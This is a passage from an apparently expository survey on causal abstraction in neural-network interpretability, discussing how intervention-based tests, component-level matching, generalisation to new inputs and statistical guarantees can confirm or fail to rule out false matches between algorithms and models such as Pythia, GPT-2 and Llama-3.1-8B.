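A network may also carry a variable that it doesn't use on the task under study. A language model doesn't need a subject's gender to choose between "is" and "are", but it does to choose between "he" and "she", so removing gender would harm performance only on the second task. Harding's definition handles this by tying use to a particular task, and a claim that a model encodes gender should also specify the task.

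The gender example also shows a limit to what naturalness can establish. A parasite feature can steer along a direction the model normally uses, so a swap can move a state into a region that natural inputs also occupy, and the later layers will process that state as usual.

Redundancy causes the opposite error. If a network holds two copies of a variable, removing one may have no effect even though the network uses both. Later components can also compensate for a loss. This is a problem for Liu and Chen's own test as well as for the removal of Llama's supposed carry plane.

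Removing every copy of the variable would deal with redundancy, but it requires finding them all. Larger removals also create less natural states, so the network may fail because the state is unfamiliar rather than because the variable is missing. Removing the same number of random directions gives a baseline for this damage, though random directions may affect the network less than the ones it uses for other purposes. A large and specific drop in performance is therefore good evidence that the network uses the variable, but the absence of a drop is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

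### Matching each step to a part of the network

A stricter approach compares the steps of the algorithm with parts of the network, instead of comparing only what the two do under intervention. Lorenz and Tull define a component-level abstraction, in which every step c of the algorithm corresponds to an arrangement π(c) of the network's components. Each pair must satisfy

c ∘ τ = τ ∘ π(c)

where τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's, and ∘ means that the function on the right runs first. This is the consistency condition of ordinary causal abstraction, applied to each step separately.

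For the network to implement the algorithm y = v XOR b, some part of it would have to take in v and b and combine them. The network has already computed the answer in the two-neuron layer, and the later layers only check a sign. Nothing after the two-neuron layer combines v and b, so the false match fails.

This conclusion depends on counting only the network's own parts. If the researcher first rewrites the network in the coordinates of φ, then φ⁻¹ becomes part of the next component. Together, φ⁻¹ and the sign check do combine v with b, so the equation holds. Component-level matching therefore needs the same safeguard as removal, which is to keep φ out of the components it is supposed to describe.

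Lorenz and Tull derive the mathematical conditions for this stronger relation between causal models, but leave open how often typical abstractions satisfy them. Applying the relation to a language model requires knowing which components do what. The study of months and weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B shows much of this for the addition step, but not for the step that converts 14 to February.

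## Judging the claim by its predictions on new inputs

A map φ of any form or complexity might be acceptable if the claim it supports predicts how the network behaves on inputs not used to fit φ. To test this, researchers fit φ on some data, freeze it, and check whether the algorithm still describes the network on other inputs.

### Implementing an algorithm and explaining behaviour

Geiger, Harding and Icard give this criterion a philosophical basis in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They accept a definition of implementation that puts no limit on φ, along with the consequence of Theorem 1, because they think a causal explanation describes what would happen under various manipulations, and a perfect φ provides exactly that. Someone with φ could set "the first pair matches" to true or false, leave the other variables alone, and get the predicted answer. On this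 view, the proof of Theorem 1 gives a method for controlling a network.

However, they deny that every true claim of implementation explains much. One of their examples is a circuit for hierarchical equality that computes two values:

d1 = (x1 = x2)

d2 = ((x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4))

The circuit outputs d2 and never stores whether x3 equals x4. But d1 equals d2 exactly when x3 equals x4, so a map can define v1 as d1 and v2 as (d1 = d2). With this map, the algorithm "both equality relations" abstracts the circuit perfectly. To set v1 to true, however, a researcher must fix d1 at true and replace d2's rule with one that compares only x3 with x4. Many people would deny that this circuit solves the task by comparing two stored equalities. Geiger, Harding and Icard think this intuition comes from our standards for good explanations, not from the definition of implementation.

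If we only wanted to explain a fixed list of inputs and outputs, they think a perfect φ would be almost all we need. But researchers usually observe a small sample of behaviour and want to know what the network would do on other inputs, or after further training. Their example is a child who compares pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If she uses "both equality relations", she should also be able to compare pairs of arrows once she can tell up from down. If she can't, she had at best represented sameness for a narrower range of objects.

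For networks, they cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who located variables with linear maps and used those variables to predict a model's behaviour on variants of a task. For instance, a model that can tell whether a price lies between two others might receive the prices in Turkish lira. Roughly, the model answered correctly when it had fitted the new input to the algorithm it already used.

A map φ gains support only if swaps on new inputs succeed, or if the variable it reads from the hidden state predicts when the network will go wrong. Predicting that the network will be right is not enough. "And-Or" and "And-Or-And" give the same output on every input, so a network's ordinary accuracy on new inputs is not evidence for one over the other, or for any particular φ.

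Geiger, Harding and Icard think maps "sufficiently foreign to the way the system itself works" are unlikely to yield accurate predictions on new inputs. They suggest this may be part of the reason for preferring linear maps, but expect the right restriction to differ between brains and networks, and between tasks. Their criterion therefore keeps restrictions on φ but makes choosing them an empirical question.

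### Why the theorem makes no predictions

Building the φ in the proof of Theorem 1 requires complete information about the hidden states and the later layers. Someone with this information can already look up what the network does on any input, so φ gives them no new predictions.

If the builder has seen only half of the inputs, the lookup table covers only a quarter of the pairs of base and source inputs. The proof shows only that a map exists, so it gives no rule for the remaining pairs.

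Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude from the experiments of Sutter and colleagues that these maps are strikingly hard to find, even with multi-layer reversible networks. They are hard to find for "identity of first argument" but not for the algorithms with two-valued variables, so researchers cannot always rely on this difficulty to prevent false matches.

### New sentences and new names

Sutter and colleagues obtained perfect scores on untrained Pythia models when they tested new sentences with familiar names, so a false match can generalise to new examples from the same distribution.

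In an appendix, they repeated the test on Pythia-410M, at layer 12, with separate names for training and testing:

| Network | Map | Result with separate names |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | RevNet | No alignment found |
| Fully trained | RevNet | Perfect alignment |
| Fully trained | Orthogonal | Reasonably high alignment |

Sutter and colleagues write in their discussion, without qualification, that the map "fails to generalise", but their appendix reports this failure only for the untrained network. They suggest that the untrained network's score may depend on the same names appearing in the training and test sets. Plausibly, random weights give each name an unrelated vector. A RevNet can learn to recognise and compare the names in its training data, but this would not help it with an unfamiliar name. The trained model may already represent the order of any names in the same way, so φ only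 has to find that representation.

False matches sometimes generalise to new items more easily than this. In the hierarchical equality task, each object consists of four numbers from a continuous range, so practically every object in the test data is new. RevNets still reached over 80% on an untrained network. Unlike a new name, which may have no training examples near it, the new objects lie among more than a million training examples, so a smooth comparison learned from those examples can extend to them.

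The test on new names covers one task and one layer of one model, and compares only a trained network with an untrained one. Choosing between algorithms would require fitting a rival algorithm to the trained network too, and checking whether that match holds for new names.

### New templates and new combinations of swaps

If a test uses new names but keeps the same sentence templates, a map that relies on the usual distance between two names would pass. The map might fail when a new template puts an extra clause between them. Testing on new templates still does not exclude every suspicious match, since the disputed direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2's MLP kept its effect there too.

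Researchers can also keep the same inputs and test new combinations of interventions. They could train φ on swaps of one variable at a time, then swap two variables at once, each from a different source. If the later layers combine the variables, they should handle the joint swap without further training. The proof's lookup table would lack the entries for joint swaps. In the three-shape task, with one coordinate for each of two variables and one left over, single swaps would fill only 13,041 of the table's 531,441 entries, or about 2.5%. Sutter and colleagues' experiment on "both equality relations" was not a test of this kind, because a third of the training examples already swapped both variables.

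The size of a swap matters too. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, compressed a network that recognises handwritten digits by reducing a layer of 512 neurons to 256. He then compared the original and compressed networks under matching swaps, in which each remaining coordinate had a fixed chance of taking its value from another image. The table gives the share of swaps, in percent, after which the two networks gave the same answer:

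| Method of compression | 10% chance of a swap | 50% chance of a swap |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the neurons that vary least | 99.0 | 68.9 |
| Merging neurons with learned linear formulas | 98.4 | 55.9 |
| Removing neurons at random | 95.4 | 52.1 |

A researcher who tested only the milder swaps would have accepted compressed networks that often disagree with the original under the stronger ones.

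A more demanding test moves states between tasks, as Feucht and colleagues did with addition and months.

### What a finite test cannot exclude

Suppose a network receives two numbers, x1 and x2, copies x1 to its output and ignores x2. The available data contains only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1). A researcher proposes an algorithm that stores x2 in a variable v and outputs v. The researcher then assigns v to the neuron that holds the network's copy of x1. Every swap succeeds because x1 and x2 are always equal in this data, even though the network's output depends only on x1. The input (1, 0) reveals the mistake, since the algorithm outputs 0 and the network outputs 1.

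More data solves the problem in this case, but a similar problem exists for any finite set of tests. If a network and an algorithm agree on n numbered inputs, we can build a second network that also receives each input's number. The second network behaves like the first when the number is at most n, but adds 1 to every activation when the number is larger. All tests on the original n inputs give the same results for both networks, yet the algorithm may fail for the second network on input n + 1. No finite set of tests can rule this out without an assumption about how the network behaves on untested inputs.

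The same is true of any scientific generalisation, and there is no obvious reason why training would make a network react to the number of a test case. But networks learn mechanisms that work on most inputs and fail on adversarial examples, which people design to cause errors. Researchers should therefore state which inputs a claim about a mechanism covers. Even then, correct predictions do not guarantee a correct explanation. If the researcher restricts the claim above to inputs where x1 = x2, all its predictions come true, but the network still ignores x2.

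### Sorting inputs by whether the abstraction holds

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a method for finding the inputs on which an abstraction holds. The method removes the inputs the network gets wrong and draws a graph with a point for each remaining input. A line joins two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions for every variable. The method then looks for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are joined, and trains a classifier to predict whether new inputs belong to it.

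They demonstrated it on GPT-2 Small, which they had fine-tuned to evaluate a formula of the form

y = (o1 and o2) or o3

Each o is a simple fact about the input, such as whether two of its tokens are equal, and is true half the time. The model was 99.7% accurate. The analysis began with a deliberately incomplete algorithm whose only variable was the answer, y. At one token in layer 7, DAS found a match for y with an IIA of about 78%, well above chance but far from perfect.

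The sorting method explained this score. The swaps worked among inputs where "o1 and o2" was false, and the answer there depends only on o3, so the block that DAS had found evidently held o3, not y. If the three facts are independent, copying o3 gives the output required for y in 13 of 16 cases, or 81%, which is close to the observed score and supports this reading.

Swaps also succeeded among the inputs where "o1 and o2" was true, but this is weak evidence because y is always true for those inputs, so a swap that did nothing would also succeed. Most failures came from swaps between the two groups. Li and colleagues therefore made "o1 and o2" a separate variable, and DAS found a nearly perfect match for it at a later token. They repeated the procedure on a weaker, earlier match for this variable and discovered that o1 was a further step.

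IIA is high within a group partly because the method selects inputs whose swaps succeeded. The classifier provides a check on this. Li and colleagues trained one classifier on the truth values of the three facts and another on features from a sparse autoencoder. Both could predict the group of unseen inputs, and their predictions largely agreed, so the boundary was not due to chance in the sample.

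The method works only when some swaps fail. If a RevNet produces a perfect score for the wrong algorithm, every pair of inputs is joined and there is nothing to sort. The method can therefore improve an imperfect linear match, but it cannot detect that a flexible map is wrong when all of its swaps succeed.

### Statistical guarantees for intervention scores

An IIA measured on a few thousand swaps is only an estimate. Asiaee treats it as the average of a score over two stated distributions, one of inputs and one of interventions. With n independent swaps, the estimate is within ε of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ if

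n ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

where log is the natural logarithm. At 95% confidence, a margin of five percentage points requires 738 swaps, and a margin of one point requires 18,445.

This guarantee holds only if researchers choose n in advance. In practice they often check the results as they arrive and stop when the score looks good, which makes errors more likely. Asiaee instead uses confidence sequences, ranges that contain the true average at every sample size at once with the stated probability. One version imagines a gambler who bets against a candidate average m. After n results B, the gambler's capital is

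K(m) = (1 + λ₁(B₁ − m)) × … × (1 + λₙ(Bₙ − m))

Each λ sets the size and direction of a bet and depends only on earlier results. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 5%. The method therefore rules out any m for which the capital reaches that level.

The betting method needs far fewer trials than a simpler confidence sequence when the results vary little. For the digit network with its least variable neurons removed, the betting method took 64 trials to establish agreement of at least 90% under mild swaps, while the simpler method took 1,141. In another experiment, Asiaee ran GPT-2 Small on altered prompts for the indirect object task and restored 13 attention heads to their normal activations. The betting method took 357 trials to establish that this recovered at least 95% of the model's normal behaviour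 on average, which the simpler method could not establish in 2,000 trials.

The method also lets researchers look for failures without biasing the score. They can sample more swaps like those that have failed, then give these swaps less weight in the average.

These guarantees solve part of the problem with finite tests. If 300 swaps drawn at random from a distribution all succeed, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of swaps from that distribution would fail. Some rare swaps could still fail, and the guarantee does not cover inputs from other distributions, such as sentences with new names when the tests used only familiar ones.

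A guarantee also doesn't show that a high score is meaningful. The RevNets' perfect scores on untrained Pythia models could receive a guarantee too, because the swaps do succeed. Asiaee himself distinguishes estimating a score reliably from determining whether the abstraction captures the network's causal structure.

### False matches that generalise

The main objection to judging φ by its predictions is that false matches may generalise as well as true ones, and the evidence shows that they do on new examples from the same distribution. Sutter and colleagues trained a network to run "And-Or", and a RevNet map also matched it perfectly to "And-Or-And" on swaps outside the map's training data.

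Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that both people and neural networks tend to learn compact solutions, which gives some reason to attribute short, general algorithms to a network that generalises well. But a RevNet is also a neural network, and it may learn the same short algorithm when trained as an alignment map. Testing on new inputs therefore penalises a map that memorises answers, but not one that learns to compute them.

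New words are a harder test, and the untrained Pythia model failed it. But false matches in trained models can pass it. Parasite features kept working on sentences with new nouns and adjectives. A trained network has already learned features that apply to many words, so a false match that uses those features can generalise as far as they do. This evidence and the result for the MLP direction in GPT-2 both come from linear maps. None of these studies used new words to test a nonlinear match between a trained language model and a wrong algorithm.

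Some false matches make predictions that are easy to refute. The algorithm that derives verb number from gender predicts that Pythia will write "the woman are" without any intervention, but Pythia does not. The false carry variable in Llama-3.1-8B is harder to refute, because its algorithm gives the right answer to every sum. The claim that the model uses this variable still predicts that the model's answer will be off by ten whenever the variable has the wrong value, but the model makes few errors on which to test this.
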